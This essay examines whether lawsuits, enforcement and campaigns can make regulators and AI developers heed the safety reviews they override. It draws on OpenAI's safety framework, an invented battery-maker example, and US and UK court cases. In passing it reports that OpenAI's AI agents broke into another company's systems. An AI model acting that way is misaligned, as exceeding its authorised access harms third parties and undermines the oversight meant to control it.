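# Can lawsuits and public pressure make regulators and AI developers heed the safety reviews they reject?

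## What does it mean to ignore a safety review, and what can outsiders do about it?

A safety review is an assessment of a risk, by an institution's own staff or by experts it appointed, that informs a decision. Institutions usually ask for one before they make a dangerous decision. A drug regulator has a panel of doctors assess a new medicine, a hospital has an ethics board read the plan of a trial, and an AI company tests how much a new model would help a hacker. An override is a decision by the institution's leaders that goes against the review's finding or recommendation.

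When an organization's leaders override a safety review, the people who bear the risk often work elsewhere. They can sue, ask a government lawyer to sue, or apply public pressure. How well this works depends a good deal on what kind of review it was and how the leaders overrode it.

### Advice and veto

Some reviews are only advice. The US Food and Drug Administration holds public hearings before expert committees, but the rule in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* gives its Commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do next, so the Commissioner can go against a committee without breaking any rule.

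The ethics boards that vet medical research have more power. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Review by institution*, hospital or university officials may not approve research without the board's approval, though they may still reject research it has approved.

The main safety policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is closer to the drug committees. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of staff recommends whether to release a model, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair, and they can decide without the group so that it can't "filibuster". The board can reverse their decisions. The framework also requires a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field to have sufficient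 safeguards before release. This rule doesn't work as a veto, because the person who wants to release the model also decides, subject to the board, whether the safeguards are sufficient.

In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must go through before each new stage of development and release. But requiring a review gives the reviewers a veto only if a bad review stops the model from moving to the next stage.

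### Open and buried overrides

The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) describe roughly how a government can openly override advice. Under these principles, independent scientific advice should be public unless there is an overriding reason such as national security, and ministers should not reject it before publication. A minister who is inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the committee's chair first, and the government should then explain its reasons publicly. The UK government's *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees*, updated in July 2026, still call for that public explanation. However, the 2010 principles cover independent advisers and exclude civil servants, and many safety reviews are done by an institution's own employees.

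OpenAI has voluntarily made a similar promise. In the framework, it commits to publishing its reasoning for major releases, though it may redact some of it. Its employees can also ask for a summary of what the advisory group recommended.

How much the public can learn from outside reviews of a private company depends on the terms the company has agreed to with the reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI let in assessors from four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the conditions set out by one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new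 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list, though OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others. These terms make it hard to suppress a finding completely, but a finding could still reach the public without the evidence behind it.

Leaders can also ignore a review less visibly, by giving the reviewers a week for a job that needs three months or by announcing the decision while the tests are still running. Strictly speaking, they have not overridden anything, because no finding exists yet. Leaders who expect bad news therefore have a reason to keep it from being written down, and outsiders who look for a memo proving that they ignored a warning will not find one.

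### When an override is right

In an invented example, a company called Northfield makes a battery that stores electricity in people's homes. Its engineers find a fault that makes the battery overheat in hot weather. They expect one fire a year for every 10,000 batteries, and they recommend a redesign that will take six months. The chief executive decides to ship without it. Northfield also needs a licence from a federal agency, whose staff review the same test results and recommend refusal. The head of the agency grants the licence anyway, so a company and a public body have both overridden the same warning.

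They may not have been mistakes. Northfield expects to sell 50,000 batteries, so the engineers' figure comes to five fires a year for as long as the batteries stay installed, but nobody asked the engineers about power cuts. If a winter without backup power would kill a dozen people who depend on breathing machines at home, a leader who ships in autumn and replaces the faulty units in spring may well be right.

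The engineers could also be wrong about the fires, perhaps because they tested forty units in an oven that runs hotter than any basement. Reviewers also have an incentive to be too cautious, because they are much more likely to be blamed for passing a battery that burns down a house than for holding back one that would have kept a breathing machine running in a power cut.

The UK principles allow for this by asking advisers to accept that science is only part of the evidence and to respect the government's democratic mandate to weigh the rest. That defence works better for the agency than for Northfield, whose chief executive is unelected and makes money from one of the two answers. In either case, it matters whether the leader weighed fires against power cuts when making the decision or thought of the power cuts only after the first lawsuit.

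### Five routes for outsiders

Outside pressure can expose the review so that other people can act on it. It can also make those who override the review lose money, reputation or votes, or lead to an order to change course.

The results also differ. In a procedural correction, someone makes the institution reconsider or explain its decision, though it may reach the same decision again. In a substantive correction, the institution does what the review recommended, which for Northfield means the redesign. In a compensation-only result, the victims get money but the battery stays on sale unchanged.

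| Route | Who can start it | What it can compel | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review of a public body | Someone whom the decision harms or is about to harm | Cancellation of the decision, or a fresh one | After the decision, possibly before any harm |
| Tort suit | The injured, or the family of the dead | Money, and documents along the way | Almost always after harm |
| Government enforcement | An attorney general or an agency | Documents, penalties, a change of conduct | Before or after harm |
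| Suit over a charter or directors' duties | Usually a shareholder; for a charity, usually an attorney general | Money for the company, sometimes a halt to a decision | Before or after harm |
| Campaign | Anyone | Nothing, unless legislators take it up | Any time, even before the decision |

### Suing the agency

For example, a tenant whose landlord has ordered a Northfield battery for the basement can ask a federal court to examine whether the licence was lawful. This is called judicial review, and US plaintiffs usually seek it under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA).

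The tenant first needs standing, the right to bring the case. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that she must have a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the injury must be traceable to the agency's action, and that a ruling in her favour must be likely to remedy it. She has a decent claim to standing, though a judge might find a yearly risk of one in 10,000 insufficient. Someone three states away who merely objects to the licence does not have standing.

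She must also challenge a "final" action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The licence qualifies, but a staff recommendation on its own generally does not, and neither does sloppiness across the licensing programme. By default, she has six years from her injury to sue. If the agency is delaying a decision that the law requires it to make, a court can compel it to act.

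Suppose she wins, say because the agency's head never explained why the staff's tests were wrong. The ordinary remedy is vacatur, which means the court cancels the licence and it no longer has force for anyone. Courts commonly also remand the matter, sending it back to the agency to reconsider. An injunction orders a party to do or stop doing something. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains that vacatur requires her to prove only that the licence was unlawful. For a permanent injunction she must also show, among other things, that money or some other remedy would not cure her harm and that the order serves the public interest. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Hite, 2025) finds that injunctions are the less common remedy in suits over environmental reviews.

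Winning a lawsuit may not keep the battery out of the tenant's basement. A court can send the decision back to the agency without cancelling it, known as remand without vacatur, which leaves the licence in force while the agency works on a better explanation. In *Remand Without Vacatur* (2013), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, counted more than seventy such decisions by a single appeals court.

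Vacatur is also in dispute. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit, and the Justice Department has argued since 2018 that courts should not cancel a rule for everyone either. Ending vacatur would most hurt people like the tenant. A bank that successfully challenges a banking rule can get an exemption from it, but the agency doesn't regulate the tenant, so there is nothing to exempt her from. For this reason, Justice Kavanaugh has argued that courts must keep the power to cancel an agency's action outright. The Congressional Research Service thinks *CASA* casts doubt on vacatur without deciding whether courts can use it. *In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) argues that the ruling left remedies this broad intact under the APA.

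Even after a court fully vacates the license, the agency can license the same battery again with thirty pages of reasons attached. The correction is only procedural unless the agency reconsiders and requires the redesign, which would make it substantive.

The APA also provides no money damages, though a separate statute, the Federal Tort Claims Act, allows them for some wrongs by agency employees. If the battery is already on sale and the tenant asks the agency to act against Northfield, courts will probably let a refusal stand, because they presume that the decision not to enforce is the agency's to make. The APA covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to the chief executive's override.

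### Suing the company

That changes once a battery burns down a house, because the owner can then bring a tort suit, a claim for a civil wrong such as negligence or selling a defective product. She has to prove that the fault caused her fire. If the case survives Northfield's first attempts to have it thrown out, it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The owner can obtain the engineers' report this way, but the public may not see it, since a judge can restrict access and the parties can settle on confidential terms.

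The report can also increase what Northfield has to pay. Suppose compensation costs Northfield $1 million a fire, or $5 million a year, and the redesign costs $40 million. Northfield could pay claims for eight years before they cost as much as the redesign. But most US states let juries add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish conduct such as knowingly disregarding a danger, and a report that predicted the fires is strong evidence that the company knew. If juries added $7 million in punitive damages to each claim, the fires would cost $40 million in the first year. Even then, a court would not normally order a redesign, so a company that prefers to pay damages can keep doing so.

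An attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, can sue Northfield even if no house has burned. If the company advertised the battery as safe in hot weather, the attorney general can sue it for deceiving customers, and can usually demand documents before suing. The suit can seek penalties and an injunction, and a settlement can commit Northfield to a recall and the redesign. Of the routes that end in court, this is the most direct way to get a substantive correction at a private company. Its weakness is that the tenant can write letters urging a suit, but the attorney general decides whether to bring one.

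Shareholders can sue directors, normally on the company's behalf, for breaching their duties to it. US courts give directors wide latitude in business decisions, so a board that read the engineers' report and shipped in good faith is fairly safe, though one that never arranged to hear about fires is at greater risk of liability. Any damages usually go to the company, not to the people whose houses burned. A suit over the charter, the document that sets out what a company is for, would be weak against Northfield if its charter allows any lawful business, as most do. Such a suit is stronger where the founders wrote in a public purpose, or where the institution is a charity and an attorney general can hold it to its mission.

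### Campaigns

The last route is public pressure, which people can apply without going to court, being injured or owning shares. For example, an engineer gives the report to a newspaper, Northfield's staff sign a letter, a chain of landlords cancels its order, and a pension fund asks awkward questions at the annual meeting. None of them can compel the company to act. Legislators can, because they can summon the chief executive to testify and change the licensing law, but they tend to act late.

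Unlike nearly every lawsuit, a campaign can start before the decision is made, when it is easier to influence. But an outsider has to know that the review exists, and the engineer who tells them may lose her job. The effect of the leak is hard to predict. An insurer that reads the report and refuses to cover homes with the battery could force the redesign within a month. It is also possible that the insurer does nothing, the newspaper drops the story, and Northfield ships the battery in autumn as planned.

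## When can a court make a regulator act on its own experts' findings?

Suppose the tenant's case against the Northfield licence reaches a judge. Under the APA, the judge can cancel the agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To decide this, the judge reads the agency's record, meaning the staff reports, test data and public comments it had when it made the decision, along with the reasons it gave at the time. The judge doesn't decide whether the battery is safe, so if the agency's reasons connect with the evidence, the licence stands, even if the judge would have refused it.

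US courts have required agencies to make reasoned decisions for over a century, according to Pierce's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026). The version of this requirement they use now comes from *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about seat belts in which Justice White listed four ways an agency can fail. It can rely on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignore an important aspect of the problem, give an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or give one so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

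The head of Northfield's regulator would fail this test if she wrote that the battery doesn't overheat when her staff's tests show that it does. She would probably pass if she accepted their results and explained, with figures, why power cuts are the greater danger. So a leader can usually still reject a safety review under this test, as long as she addresses its findings and states them accurately.

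### State Farm

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or self-fastening seat belts to protect people who don't buckle up. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that this equipment could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in July 1980 it still expected the equipment to save 9,000 lives a year once every car had it. In February 1981 a new Secretary of Transportation reopened the question, citing the car industry's difficulties, and later that year NHTSA dropped the rule before any carmaker had to comply.

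NHTSA had a respectable reason. It had assumed that 60% of new cars would get airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and drivers could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency said it could no longer count on the rule, which would cost about $1 billion, to raise belt use by even 5 percentage points.

State Farm and other insurers sued, and all nine justices agreed that NHTSA's reasoning had a gap. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency's own analysis from October 1981 still described as effective. NHTSA didn't mention that option when it explained why it was dropping the rule. The industry's lawyers offered some reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. Justice White refused to consider them because a regulator must defend its decision with the reasons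 it gave when it made the decision, not ones offered after it is sued.

The justices split five to four over the detachable automatic belts. Surveys had found that belt use more than doubled in cars with automatic belts, but the majority accepted that NHTSA could discount the surveys because the owners were unusual and their cars wouldn't start with the belts undone. It faulted the agency, however, for overlooking inertia, since an automatic belt works unless the driver detaches it, whereas a manual belt has to be fastened each time. The four dissenters thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough on this point, and added that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one.

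The majority also left agencies a good deal of room. An agency can drop a safety rule because it is seriously uncertain whether the rule will work, but it can't merely cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence it does have and why it isn't waiting for more.

White sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could keep the rule, amend it, or drop it again with better reasons. Courts rarely dictate the result, though a judge did in 2013 in a case about the emergency contraceptive Plan B.

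In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole reinstated the requirement. She phased it in from the autumn of 1986, with all new cars covered from September 1989. Carmakers would be released from it if states with two-thirds of the US population passed sufficiently strict seat-belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met her conditions, so the requirement took full effect. In 1991 Congress went further and made airbags compulsory in cars from the 1998 model year.

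The insurers therefore got a substantive correction, about six years later than the original rule would have delivered it. How much of it the ruling caused is unclear. Dole could have lawfully dropped the rule again if she had dealt properly with airbags, but she would have had to do so in public, despite her own agency's estimate of the lives at stake.

### Fermi 1

Three trade unions that challenged a nuclear reactor near Detroit in 1956 lost their case, even though the government's own experts had explicitly warned about the reactor.

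The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build Fermi 1 on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, and its coolant, liquid sodium, can burn or explode on contact with air or water. In November 1955 part of the core of a much smaller government breeder in Idaho had melted during an experiment that went wrong within two seconds.

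The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) quotes the committee's letter of 6 June 1956, in which the committee found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The committee wanted more experiments, and if those didn't settle its doubts about containing an accident, it wanted the government to build a true prototype.

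Three weeks later Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking in August, although the AEC hadn't yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions into the public record. The AEC refused to give the letter to Michigan's governor and asked the congressional committee that oversaw it to keep the letter confidential, although an AEC official had already given the company a copy. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to let the company build the reactor, on condition that it show the reactor was safe before running it.

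It is debatable whether the AEC overrode the committee. The committee had doubted that the reactor could run safely, but the permit only allowed the company to build it. The company had also promised to do many of the tests the committee asked for. Rogers McCullough, the committee's chairman, told his colleagues afterwards that he didn't think the AEC had gone against their advice.

The unions, which had many members in the area, disagreed. Their motives were mixed, since they also wanted the government rather than private utilities to develop nuclear power. Southern (2014), in *Changing Nature*, disputes the view that safety was only a pretext for that goal and treats the case as a pioneering environmental protest.

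The unions first had to argue their case before the AEC itself, at hearings in 1957. As Mazuzan and Walker recount, an AEC official warned the agency's consultants that testifying voluntarily could break conflict-of-interest law and expose them to prosecution. The AEC dominated the field, and no nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. The AEC upheld the permit in 1958 and again in 1959.

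In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for the unions by two votes to one. The majority held that the AEC had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation, and that its findings were too ambiguous to meet that standard. The court ordered construction to stop within fifteen days. The company got the order suspended while it appealed, and kept building.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine* (1961). Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, upheld the permit although he called the committee's report "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety. The AEC's regulation let it wait until the company applied to operate the reactor before deciding definitively whether it was safe, and Brennan deferred to the agency's reading of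 both the regulation and the Atomic Energy Act.

Justice Douglas objected in dissent that the later stage would be too late. Once a company has spent millions on a reactor, he wrote, the momentum is on its side, and no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". The majority replied that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment, that the company was building at its own risk, and that the unions could contest the operating licence. This was a fair legal answer, but an agency influenced by the money already spent is unlikely to admit it in the record a court would review.

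By then Congress had changed the procedure. In September 1957 it made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body, required it to report on every application for a power reactor, and made those reports public. *General Electric Test Reactor* (1957), a letter about a reactor in California, is one of the committee's first reports under the amended law.

The unions deserve only part of the credit. The row in Congress began with Murray's disclosure, two months before the unions filed anything, and the law passed nearly four years before the Supreme Court ruled on their suit. But the unions helped get the committee's letter released. In their petition, they accused the AEC of suppressing it, and while preparing for the hearing the commissioners learned that the company had held a copy since June. The commissioners decided they had to publish the letter, and did so in October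 1956. The petition also led to the first contested licensing hearing in the AEC's history, and the agency began to discuss regulation and its promotional work in separate meetings.

Fermi 1 started up anyway in 1963. On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal radioactivity escaped from the plant. The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

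The accident only partly vindicates the committee. In its letter, the committee had concentrated on how the reactor would behave as it heated up and whether the containment could withstand a severe meltdown. The accident was caused by a loose piece of metal, and the containment held. Harvey Brooks, one of the committee's more optimistic members, came closer to predicting it in a letter that same June. He warned that without a prototype there would be serious surprises, and that many could be matters of "apparently trivial detail" that nevertheless affected safety. That was a good reason to build a prototype first, but the courts never had to decide whether it was sufficient.

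### When the agency does nothing

NHTSA cancelled a rule and the AEC issued a permit, so each made a decision that could be challenged. An agency can also receive a worrying safety review and do nothing. White wrote in *State Farm* that an agency that rescinds a rule owes more explanation than one that never acted, and courts have made inaction hard to challenge.

The main obstacle is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, an unapproved use. The agency declined, and the Court wouldn't review the refusal because an agency has to choose how to use its staff and money. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption if the statute sets out when the agency must enforce.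 The Court didn't decide whether the presumption still applies when an agency abandons its responsibilities altogether.

A court's power to compel delayed action is also narrow. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (*SUWA*, 2004), the Supreme Court limited it to specific steps that the law requires. Conservationists wanted a federal land agency to control off-road vehicles in parts of Utah that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The agency had a legal duty to keep the land suitable for that protection, but the justices unanimously held that it could choose how to meet such a broad duty, so a court couldn't order any particular measure. Likewise, the tenant could enforce a law that required the regulator to answer every recall petition within 180 days, but not one that only required it to keep home batteries safe.

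If the law requires a specific step but sets no deadline, courts generally turn to six factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*:

- The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
- Congress may have indicated how fast it expected the agency to move.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health is at stake than in economic regulation.
- Speeding up one task may hold up others that matter as much or more.
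- The court considers whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
- The agency doesn't have to have acted in bad faith for the delay to be unreasonable.

The factor about health ought to help people trying to enforce a safety review. But a safety agency's other work usually concerns health too, so the agency can nearly always say that equally important work would be delayed. And a plaintiff who wins this kind of case gets an answer from the agency, which may be a refusal, as it was for the pesticide chlorpyrifos.

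Outsiders can improve their legal position by formally petitioning the agency to make a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which concerned greenhouse gases from cars, the Supreme Court confirmed that courts can review an agency's refusal of such a petition, although they give the agency a lot of latitude. A petition can therefore get an agency that has stayed silent to make a decision and give reasons that a judge can check.

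### When the statute names the reviewers

Congress can make a safety review harder to override by writing it into the law. The Clean Air Act does this for the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on national limits for common pollutants. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs in any important respect from the committee's recommendations, it must explain why, both in the proposal and when it makes the limit final. The committee and the agency are also supposed to revisit each limit every five years.

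In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles, which can lodge deep in the lungs, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Its scientific advisory committee had recommended 13 or 14. In *American Farm Bureau v. EPA* (2009), a federal appeals court held that the agency hadn't adequately explained why 15 was low enough to protect the public, including children and other vulnerable people. The court sent the limit back to the agency without striking it down, so 15 remained in force. In December 2012, under a different administration, the agency lowered the limit to 12, which was stricter than the committee's original recommendation.

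The committee fared worse over ozone, the main ingredient of smog. It unanimously recommended a limit between 60 and 70 parts per billion, but in 2008 the EPA chose 75. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the same appeals court upheld 75 as the limit for protecting health. The committee hadn't made clear whether its advice rested on a scientific finding that levels above 70 would harm people or on a view that 70 left a more prudent margin of safety. The EPA would have needed a sound scientific reason to reject a scientific finding, but the law left theSize of the safety margin to the head of the agency as a policy judgment.

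These cases suggest that reviewers who want their advice to be hard to dismiss should separate their findings from their recommendations. A finding such as "we expect one fire a year for every 10,000 batteries" is harder to reject than "we recommend a redesign", because a decision-maker can reject the recommendation just by weighing the costs differently.

The EPA lowered the ozone limit to 70 parts per billion anyway in 2015, in a later regular review. These reviews may matter as much as the duty to explain, because a committee whose advice is rejected can make its case again. But the EPA's leaders can dismiss the committee's members. They dismissed all of them in 2021, under President Biden, and again in 2025, under President Trump.

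### After the end of Chevron deference

From 1984 until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, a practice named after *Chevron v. NRDC*. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The ruling didn't end deference on facts or policy. A court will still defer heavily to the EPA's scientists on, for example, whether fine particles harm children at 14 micrograms per cubic meter of air.

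The change matters where a scientific decision depends on a legal one. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must decide whether Congress gave the agency the authority to act before it asks whether the agency acted reasonably. Under this approach, an agency that follows its experts can lose even if no judge doubts the science. But an agency that overrides its experts can no longer defend its decision by showing only that its reading of the statute is plausible. In 1961, Brennan deferred to the AEC's reading of the Atomic Energy Act. A court today would have to decide for itself what the act required before construction could begin. The unions would have had a better chance in such a court, though they might still have lost.

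Companies can also use the duty to explain against protective rules. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to cut smog that drifts across state lines. The majority thought the EPA had probably failed to explain whether the plan would still make sense if many of the states it covered dropped out. White had said in *State Farm* that the test is the same whether an agency is adding a regulation or removing one. The test therefore protects a safety review only when the incomplete explanation comes from the agency's leaders.

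### English courts

English judges also review whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was right, but they usually demand less of the regulator than US courts do. The traditional test, from the 1947 Wednesbury case, is whether the decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but there are many exceptions. A claimant must sue promptly, and normally within three months. Even if the decision was unlawful, the court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same anyway. However, the rules on who can sue are looser, and campaign groups regularly bring cases that might fail for lack of standing in a US federal court.

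English courts have sometimes required something close to the Clean Air Act's duty to explain. In *Bradley* (2008), an official ombudsman had found that government leaflets misled people about how safe their company pensions were, and the minister responsible rejected the finding. The Court of Appeal held that he could reject it only for cogent reasons, and that simply preferring his own view wasn't enough.

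The environmental group ClientEarth won three court rulings against the UK government over nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from traffic. In 2015 the Supreme Court ordered the government to produce a new plan for reducing the pollution because the country was breaching legal limits. The High Court found the new plan unlawful in 2016, partly because ministers had relied on forecasts of vehicle emissions that they knew were too optimistic. The government wrote another plan, which the High Court found partly unlawful in 2018.

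## Which regulators were made to follow reviews they had rejected, and did it last?

Ministers kept rewriting the plan after losing to ClientEarth in court. Some plaintiffs in the United States have got further, and regulators eventually followed their own experts' recommendations on an owl in 1990 and a contraceptive in 2013. Others won a ban on a pesticide but lost it two years later. An Alzheimer's drug left the market without anyone asking a court to cancel its approval. A dispute over vaccines, in which the health secretary dismissed the experts before they could advise him, is still in the courts.

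### The northern spotted owl

The northern spotted owl nests in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest, whose timber was valuable in the 1980s. In 1987 conservation groups petitioned the US Fish and Wildlife Service to list the owl for protection under the Endangered Species Act. The Service asked Mark Shaffer, its own expert on the survival of small populations, to assess the owl's risk of extinction. He concluded that the owl would probably die out in the foreseeable future if loggers kept cutting old forest, and that this was a strong reason to list it at once. In December 1987 the Service decided not to list it.

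The groups sued, and Judge Thomas Zilly ruled for them in *Northern Spotted Owl v. Hodel* in November 1988. Judges usually defer to an agency when experts disagree, but Zilly could find no expert, inside the Service or outside it, who thought the owl was safe. The Service had cited the biologist Mark Boyce as finding a low probability of extinction, but Boyce had written to say that he hadn't concluded that. Zilly wouldn't accept the Service's bare claim of expertise in place of an explanation.

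He gave the Service 90 days to explain its decision, a procedural correction that didn't require it to list the owl. But the Service had little discretion, because the Endangered Species Act requires it to decide whether to list a species on the scientific evidence alone. Unlike Northfield's regulator, which could weigh fires against power cuts, the Service couldn't take sawmill jobs into account. In February 1989 Congress's auditors added to the pressure by reporting that Service managers had changed the biologists' study in ways that played down the danger. Two months later the Service announced that it would propose listing the owl, and in June 1990 it listed the owl as threatened.

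The decision Shaffer had recommended came two and a half years after the override, and it lasted. In 1991 another judge stopped new timber sales in much of the owl's habitat until the Forest Service had a lawful plan to protect it, and logging in the region's federal forests fell steeply. The owl kept declining anyway, partly because the barred owl, a larger species from the east, moved in. In 2020 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the owl qualified for the stronger status of "endangered", but it put off the change because it had more urgent work.

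### Plan B

Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best soon after sex, so waiting to see a doctor for a prescription can keep it from working. In 2001 health groups petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let people buy emergency contraceptives without a prescription. Formulary Watch reports that in 2003 a committee of outside experts voted 23 to 4 to recommend this for Plan B, with no age limit. The committee also voted 27 to 1 that the manufacturer's data on older users could be applied to younger ones. In May 2004 the FDA's leaders refused, against the advice of both the committee and their own scientific staff.

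Campaigners sued the FDA in January 2005. Susan Wood, the head of the agency's office for women's health, resigned that August over the delay. Senators Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray held up the confirmation of a new commissioner until the agency made a decision. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription, but only to women aged 18 and over.

The plaintiffs also obtained sworn testimony from FDA officials, which people suing a regulator rarely get. Judges can look beyond an agency's record when there are strong signs of bad faith. According to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Tummino v. Hamburg*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the testimony showed that officials had decided on political grounds and that the influence appeared to reach the White House. In March 2009 Judge Edward Korman cancelled the FDA's refusal, citing "overwhelming evidence of political pressure"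 (vLex, *Tummino v. Hamburg*). He told the agency to let 17-year-olds buy the pill and to reconsider the limit for everyone younger.

That was mostly a procedural correction, and for a while it seemed to be enough. By 2011 the FDA had concluded that Plan B was safe to sell without restrictions, as Yeshua and Karst recount in *Federal Court Orders FDA to Approve OTC Emergency Contraception Without Restrictions* (2013). Then Kathleen Sebelius, President Obama's health secretary, ordered the agency to reject the manufacturer's application because, she said, the company hadn't shown that the youngest girls who might need the pill, some of them about 11, could understand the label. Five days later, the FDA rejected the campaigners' petition. In a later opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, Korman said her order had clearly prompted this refusal, although the FDA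 had tried to make it look like the result of an independent review.

On 5 April 2013 Korman ordered the FDA to grant the petition within thirty days. Another remand would have made little sense, because the FDA's scientists had already decided that people could use the pill safely without a doctor, and when he had last told the agency to reconsider, a politician had stopped it from acting on its conclusion.

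The administration resisted a little longer. On 30 April the FDA approved the one-pill version for customers aged 15 and over, with proof of age and only in shops with a pharmacy, and the next day the government appealed. An appeals court then ordered the FDA to comply immediately for the older two-pill version, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Judge Approves Government's Plan to Make Plan B One-Step Available*. In June the government offered to remove every age limit from the one-pill version instead. Korman accepted, though he complained that this rewarded Teva, the manufacturer, for a result the plaintiffs had won. The change came almost ten years after the advisers' vote and has lasted for more than a decade.

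### Chlorpyrifos

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide related to chemicals first developed as nerve agents. By 2017 US farmers used more of it, by weight, than any other conventional insecticide. The EPA allows residues in food up to limits called tolerances, and the concern was that even residues below those limits might harm children's brains before birth. The evidence came from experiments on mice and rats and from studies that followed children whose mothers had been exposed.

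Rakoff recounts in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021) how the EPA published several risk assessments between 2007 and 2016, consulted its scientific advisers repeatedly, and found the evidence increasingly persuasive. The science did leave room for argument, and in 2016 the advisers objected to EPA staff's plan to base a safe level on blood samples from a single New York study. But the agency never went on to find the existing tolerances safe.

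| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Two environmental groups petition the EPA to ban chlorpyrifos residues in food |
| August 2015 | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, orders the EPA to respond by the end of October |
| November 2015 | The EPA proposes to revoke every tolerance because it can't find them safe |
| August 2016 | The court sets a final deadline of 31 March 2017 |
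| November 2016 | The EPA's staff find the tolerances "not sufficiently health protective" |
| March 2017 | Under a new administrator, Scott Pruitt, the EPA refuses the petition and puts off the question of safety, possibly until 2022 |
| August 2018 | Three Ninth Circuit judges order a complete ban within 60 days, by two votes to one |
| February 2019 | The court agrees to rehear the case before eleven judges, which wipes out the 2018 ruling |
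| April 2019 | The eleven judges order the EPA only to rule on the groups' objections, within 90 days |
| July 2019 | The EPA rejects the objections |
| April 2021 | The original three-judge court, with one new member, gives the EPA 60 days to make the tolerances safe or revoke them |
| August 2021 | The EPA revokes them all |
| November 2023 | The Eighth Circuit, which covers much of the Midwest, cancels the ban |
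| December 2024 | The EPA proposes to revoke the tolerances again, except for eleven crops |

The groups, later joined by farmworkers' organisations and several states, won most of the court rulings before 2021, but the court's deadlines led only to the EPA's refusal in 2017. The 2018 order would have required the ban, but the EPA argued that the groups had sued too early, before it had ruled on their objections, and the eleven judges made them wait for that ruling.

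In 2021 the court could go beyond a remand because of the wording of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The act makes food containing pesticide residue illegal unless the EPA has set a tolerance for that residue. The EPA may "establish or leave in effect" a tolerance "only if" it determines that the tolerance is safe, which means a reasonable certainty of no harm from all the exposure the agency can reliably estimate. It must also make a specific finding for infants and children. If a tolerance isn't safe, the EPA "shall modify or revoke" it.

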